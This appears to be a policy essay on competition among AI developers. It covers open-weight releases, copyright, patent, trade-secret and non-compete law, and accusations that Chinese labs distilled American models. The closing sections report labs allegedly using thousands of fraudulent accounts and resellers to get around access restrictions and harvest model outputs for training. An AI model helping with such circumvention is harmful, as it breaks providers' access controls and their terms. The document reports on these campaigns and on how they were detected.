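Less than two weeks after DeepSeek's R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an online discussion that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under a licence that allows almost any use. Altman said he wanted the world to build on open AI technology made in the United States and based on democratic values. Two days later OpenAI launched a stronger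 model, GPT-5, and kept its weights private. The timing suggests that competition from DeepSeek pushed OpenAI to release weights, though only for models weaker than its best.

### Meta closes its models and opens some again

Meta seemed to be moving the other way. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of very advanced AI (Fortune, 2025). Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model, on 8 April 2026. At first it ran only in Meta's own products, though a few chosen partners could connect to it in a private preview. Fortune (2026) described this as more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which anyone could pay to use. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

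Four months later Meta started opening models again. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a group of small models for laptops, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Fortune (2026) linked the change to DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open models were getting close to the best American models. In an essay published that day, Zuckerberg argued that the United States and its allies should lead in open models because these will do a large share of the world's AI work. He said the timing was due to Meta's new AI laboratory now operating.

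In October Meta released two large models three days apart. The first, Muse Wonder, was closed, and Patience called it Meta's first frontier model. The second, Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion parameters and downloadable weights. Meta says it runs on two top-of-the-range Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them, which a small company could afford but most households could not. Its licence has "limited commercial terms", so the model is free for many developers but not all. Patience thinks Muse Spark Open will be good enough for many of the customers that Muse Wonder needs. If so, it will compete with Muse Wonder, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models do.

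In his essay, Zuckerberg also argues that spreading very advanced AI widely is the best protection against one developer dominating the world, because people and companies will then check one another. But he accepts that an AI able to improve itself might find ways to get a hundred times more out of the same hardware, and that its owner might then outmatch everyone else combined. Although he strongly supports open models, his answer to this risk depends mainly on rivals with data centres, and open weights play little part in it. He wants several laboratories to develop such AI at about the same time, and wants Meta and others to own enough computing power to keep up while using most of it to serve ordinary people.

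### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 reports spread that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies organised by Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the government not to restrict open models prematurely. It began with 35 signatories, according to Tech Policy Press, and had more than 270 by 3 August. Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and Google signed it, and OpenAI did so somewhat later.

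The signatories argue that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training it themselves, push prices down, and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. They admit that nobody can recall weights after release, but they think that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model. They defend distillation as a normal technique while condemning unlawful ways of extracting value from closed models.

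Signing the letter did not commit anyone to release anything, and Google and OpenAI still keep their strongest models closed. Many of the other signatories sell what people need in order to use open models, such as Nvidia's chips or Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. They profit when models are cheap and plentiful, whoever makes them. This explains how fierce competitors could agree on a letter, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

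Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a very dangerous path. In Anthropic's reply, three days after the letter, he wrote that the company had never asked for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the signatories mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology it would help attackers more, because someone might quickly use AI to turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

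Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, who supported the letter, is suspicious of such warnings. He observes in Tech Policy Press that the loudest ones came at about the time models were getting cheap. He also argues that a closed developer can cut off only its own customers, and that people planning serious harm can use an open model from a company outside American control. This second argument is better than the one about timing, because Sutskever was making the safety case in 2016, long before there was a market to protect. However, Amodei's first two proposals would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as the Chinese government, so his argument matches his commercial interests, just as the letter matches Nvidia's.

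### Limits on the strongest closed models

Closed models can also become less available. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, one of the Anthropic models, gave the signatories of the July letter good reason to worry about restrictions.

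Anthropic has also set its own limits on who can use its models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for access.

This arrangement probably does little to protect Anthropic's lead, since rivals can buy access to Fable and study most of what it can do. They would learn far less from a model that a company kept only for its own staff. Zuckerberg calls withholding a model in this way the most dangerous scenario, even when a laboratory sincerely justifies it on safety grounds. He proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models during training. Officials would then know what a company had built and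 could start fixing weaknesses in critical systems without delaying the public release.

### Does openness cause a firm to fall behind?

Open developers today are usually behind closed ones, but this doesn't show that publishing caused them to lose the lead. Companies choose what to publish, and the choice depends on how well they are doing and what they sell.

| Decision | The developer's position | What it risked by publishing |
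|---|---|---|
| Google publishes the transformer, 2017 | Among the leaders | No product based on it yet |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-4's details, 2023 | Leading | Sales of ChatGPT and of access to its models |
| Meta opens Llama 2, 2023 | Behind | Very little, since it sold no access |
| DeepSeek publishes R1, 2025 | Slightly behind | Some sales of its own cheap service |
| OpenAI opens gpt-oss, 2025 | Among the leaders | Some sales of its weaker models |
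| Meta keeps Muse Spark closed, April 2026 | Behind | Future sales of access |
| Meta opens Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | At the frontier with a different model | Some customers for Muse Wonder |

What a company stood to lose seems to explain its decision to publish or withhold better than whether it was behind. Being behind explains Llama 2 and R1 fairly well, but not why Meta closed Muse Spark before reaching the frontier or why Google published the transformer. Google published freely until another company built a product on its research, and OpenAI stopped once it had customers. Since 2025 both OpenAI and Meta have kept their best model and released a weaker one, which wins them goodwill and puts pressure on rivals' prices while giving up little. But this explanation was fitted to seven decisions after the fact, and a growing fear of misuse could explain some of them just as well.

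Separating the effect of openness from the reasons for it requires cases where the developer didn't choose whether its model was available. There are two, and neither is very informative. The Llama leak involved a model well short of the frontier. The Commerce Department's order took two of the strongest models away from everyone, but for only 19 days, which is too short for rivals to fall behind without them.

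## The legal record on copyright, patents, trade secrets and staff who move

Developers choose what to publish, but the law affects what they can take from others and what they can stop rivals from taking. Most of the important cases are in the United States. They may make training data more expensive, but so far they have done little to stop methods from moving between laboratories.

### Copyright and the right to train

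Anyone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. The main American exception is fair use. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the work. CCIA argues that training is fair use because developers copy books to extract statistical patterns, not to let anyone read them. Authors and publishers reply that training is unlicensed copying and that the resulting models compete with their work.

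In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether AI developers could train on copyrighted books without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought legally but could not keep a library of pirated ones. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) draws the same distinction. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had shown too little harm to their sales. He added that training without permission would often be unlawful because large numbers of machine-written books could shrink the market for human ones, a harm lawyers call market dilution. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, both judges tied their rulings to the facts before them, so other developers could not rely on either.

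On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up whose search engine answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. The law firm Stevens & Lee, in *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, had expected the case to influence AI training more widely. ROSS competed with Westlaw, a Thomson Reuters database whose editors write short summaries of legal points, called headnotes. According to the district court's earlier ruling, ROSS had asked for a licence and Thomson Reuters had refused. A contractor then wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS, using thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that this was not fair use, because ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

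The ruling protects an established company from a newcomer. Thomson Reuters had trained an AI search tool on the same headnotes, and ROSS had gone out of business long before the appeal. ROSS's program only quoted existing opinions, and the court emphasised that the case did not involve generative AI. Lawyers still expect others to test the ruling's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A general-purpose model is less obviously a substitute for any one database, so frontier developers may be in less danger than small firms that build a specialised rival.

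The largest undecided case combines a dozen or so lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and the New York Times. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to decide the fair use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the publishers say OpenAI used 10.8 million of their works, and the US government is among those supporting fair use.

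Developers can also move their training to a country with friendlier law. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image model, but dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that any of it had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Japan's broad copyright exception allows much AI training without permission. A company with data centres on several continents can use these differences more easily than a start-up.

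### What Anthropic paid for

*Bartz* ended in the largest copyright recovery in American history. On 20 July 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $1.5 billion settlement for 482,460 books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, or about $3,100 per book before costs (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the books by April. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to $101.5 million, which left about $3,127 for each book claimed, according to a calculation quoted in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

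American courts can award damages without proof of loss, usually at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the books on the list, the total would be between $362 million and $72 billion. Even a small chance of the higher figure would explain why Anthropic settled. Owners of 1,802 works opted out, and about 100 authors and publishers have sued separately. If the owners of all 1,802 works sued and won the maximum, Anthropic would owe another $270 million.

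The settlement covers Anthropic's past copying of the listed books. It does not give Anthropic a licence, and it does not cover anything Anthropic's models produce or the company's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files but can keep its trained models. The agreement also sets no precedent (The Next Web, *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*).

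Two law firms have appealed against their exclusion from the fees, and a member of the class filed a late appeal against the settlement. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, were still expected to go out in the week of 23 November 2026. Anthropic was to pay in four instalments ending in September 2027, but its $81.3 billion stock market flotation made the last $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). The whole settlement is less than 2 percent of the value of that share sale, but it would probably have bankrupted a company with a hundredth of Anthropic's resources.

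### Whether paying for data favours the rich

The price of a book depends heavily on how a developer gets it. Alsup's ruling describes how Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. The table uses an assumed cost of $20 a book for this. It also includes a 2024 offer from HarperCollins, under which an AI company would pay $5,000 per title for three years of use, split equally between author and publisher.

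| How a developer gets or pays for the books | Price per book | Cost of 482,460 books |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and scanning them (assumed price) | $20 | $10 million |
| Paying the usual minimum damages | $750 | $362 million |
| Settling on Anthropic's terms | $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Licensing them for three years at HarperCollins's price | $5,000 | $2.4 billion |
| Losing in court and paying the maximum | $150,000 | $72 billion |

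If higher courts agree with Alsup, a newcomer can collect half a million books for about the annual pay of a few senior researchers. Even seven million books, roughly the number of pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded, would cost about $140 million. Copyright would then be a small obstacle, since a newcomer could avoid a payment like the $1.5 billion by buying books instead of pirating them.

Compulsory licences would be different, because a flat fee is a fixed cost, like a training run. The invented market in which 100 million users each contribute up to $100 a year towards training can support ten developers if a year's training costs each of them $1 billion. If each also had to pay $1.5 billion a year to license books, it could support only four. If training cost $3 billion, the fee would reduce the number from three to two. Flat fees therefore favour richer developers, and they remove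 the most competitors when training is cheap enough for many companies to compete.

A royalty does less harm to small developers than a flat fee. Suppose each developer in the invented market pays 10 percent of its revenue. Each customer pays $120 a year, of which $12 goes to copyright owners and $88 is left for training, enough for eight developers at $1 billion each. But the owners would receive $1.2 billion in total, instead of $6 billion from the flat fee, so they would have reason to resist.

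It is also unclear whether developers could buy all the licences they would need. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told the same court that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. Both may be right, but about different material. A developer can negotiate with a few dozen large publishers, but not with everyone who has ever written a web page. If the law required permission for all this material, companies that already hold large amounts of their users' writing would have an advantage, provided their terms of service let them train on it.

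Free use of data does not put developers on an equal footing. If everyone may train on the same public text, computing power matters more, and the companies with the most chips can get the most out of that text. Bostrom reasoned similarly about shared algorithms. This weakens the case that fair use protects small developers. But a flat fee for data would leave the leader's advantage in computing power intact and add a second large bill for its rivals. Licensing would help a weaker developer only if the leader paid proportionally more, or if the weaker developer had valuable data that the leader could not buy.

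Copyright may stop a frontier developer from taking over every specialised market that depends on private collections. Thomson Reuters, for example, can keep its headnotes from OpenAI as well as from ROSS. But an exclusive licence could help one developer dominate, by giving the highest bidder material that no other developer may use.

The companies that trained on whatever they could find before 2025 have used the resulting models to win customers and raise money. A newcomer that must pay for training data from the start faces a cost that they avoided when they were small, though it can reduce that cost by building on an open-weight model. On balance, strict licensing would probably make the AI market more concentrated, while Alsup's approach would have little effect. Neither would determine which of the richest companies dominates.

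### Patents that hardly anyone uses

A patent lasts up to 20 years from the application date. Unlike a copyright or trade secret, it can be enforced even against a rival who later has the same idea independently. If another company had held a valid patent on the training method that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both described in January 2025, it could have sued both of them in any country where the patent applied, even if neither had copied anything.

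The number of AI patent filings a company has does not match its position at the frontier of AI. In its *Patent Landscape Report on Generative AI* (2024), the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, counted about 54,000 generative AI inventions in patent filings from 2014 to 2023. More than 38,000 came from China and about 6,300 from the United States. Tencent had the most, with 2,074, followed by the insurance company Ping An, with 1,564. Google's parent, Alphabet, had 443. These figures count filings, many of which never become patents, and do not account for an invention's importance.

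Google has the most famous patent in the field, which covers the transformer and was granted in the United States in 2019. Nearly every competitor has built on that design, yet there is no sign that Google has sued any of them over it. This may be because a rival could countersue over its own patents, a court could invalidate Google's, or infringement can be hard to prove when a competitor trains its models in private.

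American courts are suspicious of patents on abstract ideas. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the appeals court that hears patent cases rejected four patents on using machine learning to schedule events and television programmes. It held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough for a patent. A new way of training a model might still qualify.

The best-known AI patent case against a frontier developer concerned hardware. Singular Computing, a small company, accused Google of using its patented designs in the chips that run Google's AI, and asked for $1.67 billion. Google denied the claim, and the two companies settled during the trial in January 2024 without disclosing the terms. No patent owner appears to have forced a frontier language model off the market.

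### What patents did in other fields

Evidence on what might happen if AI companies enforced their patents has to come from other fields. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams studied the race to sequence the human genome. The company Celera sequenced some genes before the public Human Genome Project did. It sold access to its data and required companies to negotiate a licence for commercial use. Its rights to each gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene, and the project had sequenced all of them by 2003.

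Williams compared genes that Celera had controlled with genes that had always been public, and tracked Celera's genes before and after they became public. She counted the diagnostic tests based on each gene and the scientific papers on what it does. Celera's protection lasted two years at most, but it reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent, and Celera's genes still lagged years later.

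Celera's rights came from contracts over a database, not from patents, so they resemble a developer's terms of service more than Google's transformer patent. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams studied gene patents by comparing genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others and applicants cannot choose their examiner, so part of the outcome is close to random. On average, the patents had almost no effect on later research.

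Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found a larger effect in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015), which covers many industries. They studied 1,357 decisions by the appeals court that later decided *Recentive*. A computer assigns the court's judges to cases roughly at random, and some judges cancel patents more readily than others, which let them separate the effect of losing a patent from the qualities of the invention. When the court cancelled a patent, later inventors cited it about 50 percent more often, which suggests that the patent had been holding them back.

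That average combines fields with very different results. Patents blocked later work in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or machinery. The whole effect came from cases where large companies lost patents and small companies then did more follow-on work. AI is closest to the fields where patents blocked later work, so widespread patent enforcement by a company as large as Google might well hurt small developers most.

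Patents can also protect small developers. In *Patent Rights and Innovation by Small and Large Firms* (2015), Galasso and Schankerman used the same court decisions to study the patent owners. Those who lost a patent later patented about half as much, and the fall came entirely from small firms in fields with many large competitors. Stronger patents might therefore help a start-up with one important invention survive beside Google, even if Google's own patents held back others. Both studies measure innovation through patent citations or patent counts, which would miss discoveries that a laboratory kept secret.

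### Stolen files and hired researchers

Trade secret law is closer to how AI companies work. To win a claim under the American Defend Trade Secrets Act, an owner must show that it kept valuable information secret and that somebody took, disclosed or used it improperly. It is legal to discover the same information independently or work it out from a product obtained fairly, so developers rely on contracts to forbid distillation.

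The law works best against someone who copies files. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Prosecutors said he had taken more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of those chips into one supercomputer, while secretly working for two technology companies in China. He pasted the information into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The conviction does not show that the files helped any Chinese developer catch up.

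In an earlier dispute over self-driving cars, Waymo, Google's sister company, accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before he left to found a start-up. Uber then bought the start-up and hired him. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. Uber promised not to use Waymo's confidential information, but the dispute did not force it out of the industry.

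xAI had much less success against OpenAI. In September 2025 it accused OpenAI of hiring its employees to get at its source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She said that allegations about OpenAI's own conduct were "notably absent", as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) reports. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI encouraged any theft, or that the new staff used stolen secrets once they worked there.

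xAI tried again, concentrating on an engineer named Xuechen Li, whom it was also suing separately. It argued that OpenAI had wanted to learn from him how xAI developed and trained its Grok models. Lin dismissed the new version on 15 June and did not allow another. Asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, she reasoned, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She also found nothing to show that OpenAI's staff knew Li had disclosed anything confidential, as Konduparty (2026) reports. OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it neither had nor wanted xAI's secrets.

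Sarah Tishler, a lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*, sees xAI v OpenAI as a reminder that a company may hire from a competitor without stealing from it. That leaves much room for knowledge to spread. A researcher who copies code onto a memory stick risks prison, but one who remembers that an approach failed and steers a new employer away from it has probably saved that employer months of work with little risk of a lawsuit. Knowledge of what failed can also be a trade secret, but the old employer would have to prove that someone disclosed or used it.

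### Rules that keep staff from leaving

Non-compete agreements avoid this problem of proof by forbidding the new job itself. California has refused to enforce most of them since 1872, and a law in force since 2024 extends this to agreements signed in other states. Its courts will not stop someone from taking a job merely because they would inevitably use an old employer's secrets there, though courts in some other states will. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all non-competes nationwide, but a Texas judge blocked the rule and the commission gave up defending it in September 2025.

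In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Men in California's other computer clusters changed employers about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests that state law contributed to the difference. But Californians in other industries changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

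Michigan provides a better test because it began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old competition law. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming compared Michigan's inventors with those in states that still did not enforce them. Michigan's inventors became about 8 percent less likely to change employers than the comparison group. The effect was stronger for people with narrow technical specialities, as many AI researchers have.

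In theory, non-competes could encourage innovation, since a company may spend more on research if its staff cannot take the results to a rival. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei weighed this against the loss of mobility in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), using changes in state law between 1991 and 2014. Companies invested more when enforcement got stricter, but patenting fell by 16 to 19 percent over the ten years after a typical change. The spread of knowledge seems to have mattered more than the protection of investment. The data end well before the current AI industry began, and patents are a poor measure of what its laboratories discover.

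These studies suggest that California's rule shortens the leader's lead by letting its knowledge leak faster. The rule also lets the richest company hire its rivals' best people. In 2025 Meta offered some researchers pay packages reported to exceed $100 million. Nobel and colleagues count people as a separate component of an AI system, alongside data, code and computing power. A person can usually work full time for only one employer, so talent can concentrate at one company even as knowledge spreads. In an industry with several very rich competitors, free movement probably does more to keep them close together than to help one pull ahead, though it may leave poorer laboratories short of experienced staff.

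British courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than is reasonable. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year, with pay, for some of its British staff. If what a researcher knows loses half its value to a rival every six months, only a quarter of that value is left after a year. A year-long non-compete may therefore protect DeepMind's current methods quite well, but the researcher's general skill will still be useful to the next employer.

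Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. The former employer must pay compensation every month while the restriction lasts. Chinese developers therefore have a legal way to keep staff, which their Californian rivals lack, though it matters less for a company such as DeepSeek that publishes many of its methods. Employers in London can also use non-competes, but most of the strongest American developers are still in and around San Francisco, which suggests that non-competes do not decide who leads in AI.

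### Secrecy that never reaches a court

Court records contain only the disputes that somebody noticed and thought worth pursuing. Google discovered what Ding was doing only in late 2023, months after he had uploaded most of the files, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI company. A more careful thief might never appear in any record. Companies that discover a theft also have reasons not to sue. A plaintiff must describe its secrets to the court, hand over internal documents and publicly reveal that its security failed. Many employment disputes go to private arbitration, and the terms of settlements such as Singular's are confidential.

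Some restrictions on departing staff are financial. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the promise. The agreements concerned criticism more than technical secrets, but for years they had influenced what people said without any court ruling on them.

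Companies can also limit what each employee knows. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security after DeepSeek's rise and was restricting sensitive projects to approved staff. While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, people on the project had to check that a colleague had clearance before discussing it in a shared office. Such measures may slow the spread of methods more than trade secret law does, because employees who never learned a secret cannot take it to a rival. The measures don't appear in court records, so a small number of lawsuits could mean that little is leaking or that a lot is leaking legally.

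## Investigations of copying through model outputs

A company can guard its files and restrict its staff, but selling its model means letting customers read what the model writes. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese developers of collecting these outputs in huge numbers to train their own models. If this kind of copying is as effective as some of the accusers believe, a developer will struggle to both sell its best model widely and keep a long lead.

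### How answers become training data

In distillation, a developer asks a strong model, the teacher, questions and trains another model, the student, on the replies. Training goes through each reply word by word and, where the student gave the teacher's next word a low probability, adjusts the student's weights to make that word more likely. Models are trained on ordinary text in the same way, but distillation lets the developer request text on exactly the skills its model lacks.

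In its original, narrower sense, distillation trains a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next word, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" 60 percent, "dog" 30 percent and "fox" 10 percent. A student that sees all three figures learns that "dog" was a good second choice, which it could not learn from finished text that contains only "cat". A company can get all the probabilities from its own model or from an open-weight one. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, adds that authorised distillation sometimes uses the teacher's internal activity as well. A rival usually gets only the text, so it learns less from each answer and needs more of them.

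*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes several ways to use a teacher model. The teacher can write new problems and solve them, or find errors and duplicates in existing data. Its step-by-step reasoning is especially useful because it shows the student model how to reach an answer. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on problems whose answers a computer could check, but no simple program can judge whether a large piece of software has been translated correctly into another programming language. A strong model can, and its grades can then guide the student's training.

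Honest customers also receive material that could be used to train a model. A law firm that buys a thousand draft contracts, for example, has a thousand possible training examples. Buying outputs can cost little compared with developing the skill that produced them. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Anthropic's Claude, which would cost $1.5 million at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens. If a buyer trains a model on such outputs and publishes its weights, other developers can distil from that model without contacting the original seller.

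### What a rival cannot buy this way

A teacher model's answers do not include its weights, its training data or the record of failed experiments. They also help little with running a model cheaply for millions of users. A student model can become better than its teacher if its developer adds its own research, but the answers alone mainly help it catch up.

A student model also needs to be large enough to hold what it learns, where size means the number of weights a model uses for each word. Epoch AI compares R1's scores with those of the smaller Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

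| Model | Size | Mathematics competition (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student did not do much better on the science test than the 25 percent expected from guessing. The largest came fairly close to R1 on both tests. DeepSeek's researchers also trained the same 32-billion-weight model by trial and error, without R1's answers, and it scored only 47 percent on the mathematics competition. For a model of that size, learning from R1's answers worked much better than trial and error alone, although R1 itself first had to be trained by trial and error.

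### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the laboratories had gained access through resellers. It linked the accounts to the laboratories using IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic said it detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. It also said that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

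The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest answers, according to Just Security. In June, Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers about Alibaba, describing 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare.

The US government made its own accusation in early September, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "critical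 core" of these companies' AI development. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

On 10 September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba alone, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train three versions of Qwen. Jayaprakash (2026) reported for Reuters that Anthropic also alleged Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude, including some with sensitive information, and kept the replies as training data. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

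The accusers are well placed to know some of this, because a developer can see who sends requests to its model, how many arrive and what they ask for. It normally cannot see what a laboratory in Hangzhou or Beijing does with the replies, and it cannot tell how much worse the laboratory's next model would have been without them. Some of the traffic also had purposes other than distillation, though these too may have helped a competitor. The agencies say MiniMax's staff used Claude for everyday programming, and Anthropic says Alibaba's staff used it to build their own training systems.

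The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 first came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may mean the updates, although the dates still do not quite fit. The agencies also list one of OpenAI's openly licensed gpt-oss models as a source for Moonshot. These details suggest that the agencies did not separate permitted from forbidden sources very carefully, but they don't refute the main accusation.

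Some evidence comes from people who don't compete with the accused. The Stack reports that in August 2026, eight researchers from seven institutions published a paper suggesting that Moonshot and Z.ai may have obtained hidden reasoning from American models. Other researchers compare the words and phrases that different models use unusually often. These comparisons suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's answers to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much to believe this, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's data. Models can share phrases even if no developer copied another, since the web is now full of text that chatbots wrote.

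### Replies from China

None of the three accused laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed covered Anthropic's February post. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

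DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of this accusation in 2025, when the journal Nature published its R1 paper. It told the reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's base model had been trained on a large part of the web, including any AI-written text there.

China's government has replied more forcefully. Its foreign ministry called the September advisory unfounded accusations and smears, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026). The commerce ministry said the claims had no legal basis, that companies everywhere use distillation, and that the United States wanted to protect a monopoly in computing power and data. It promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless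 allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

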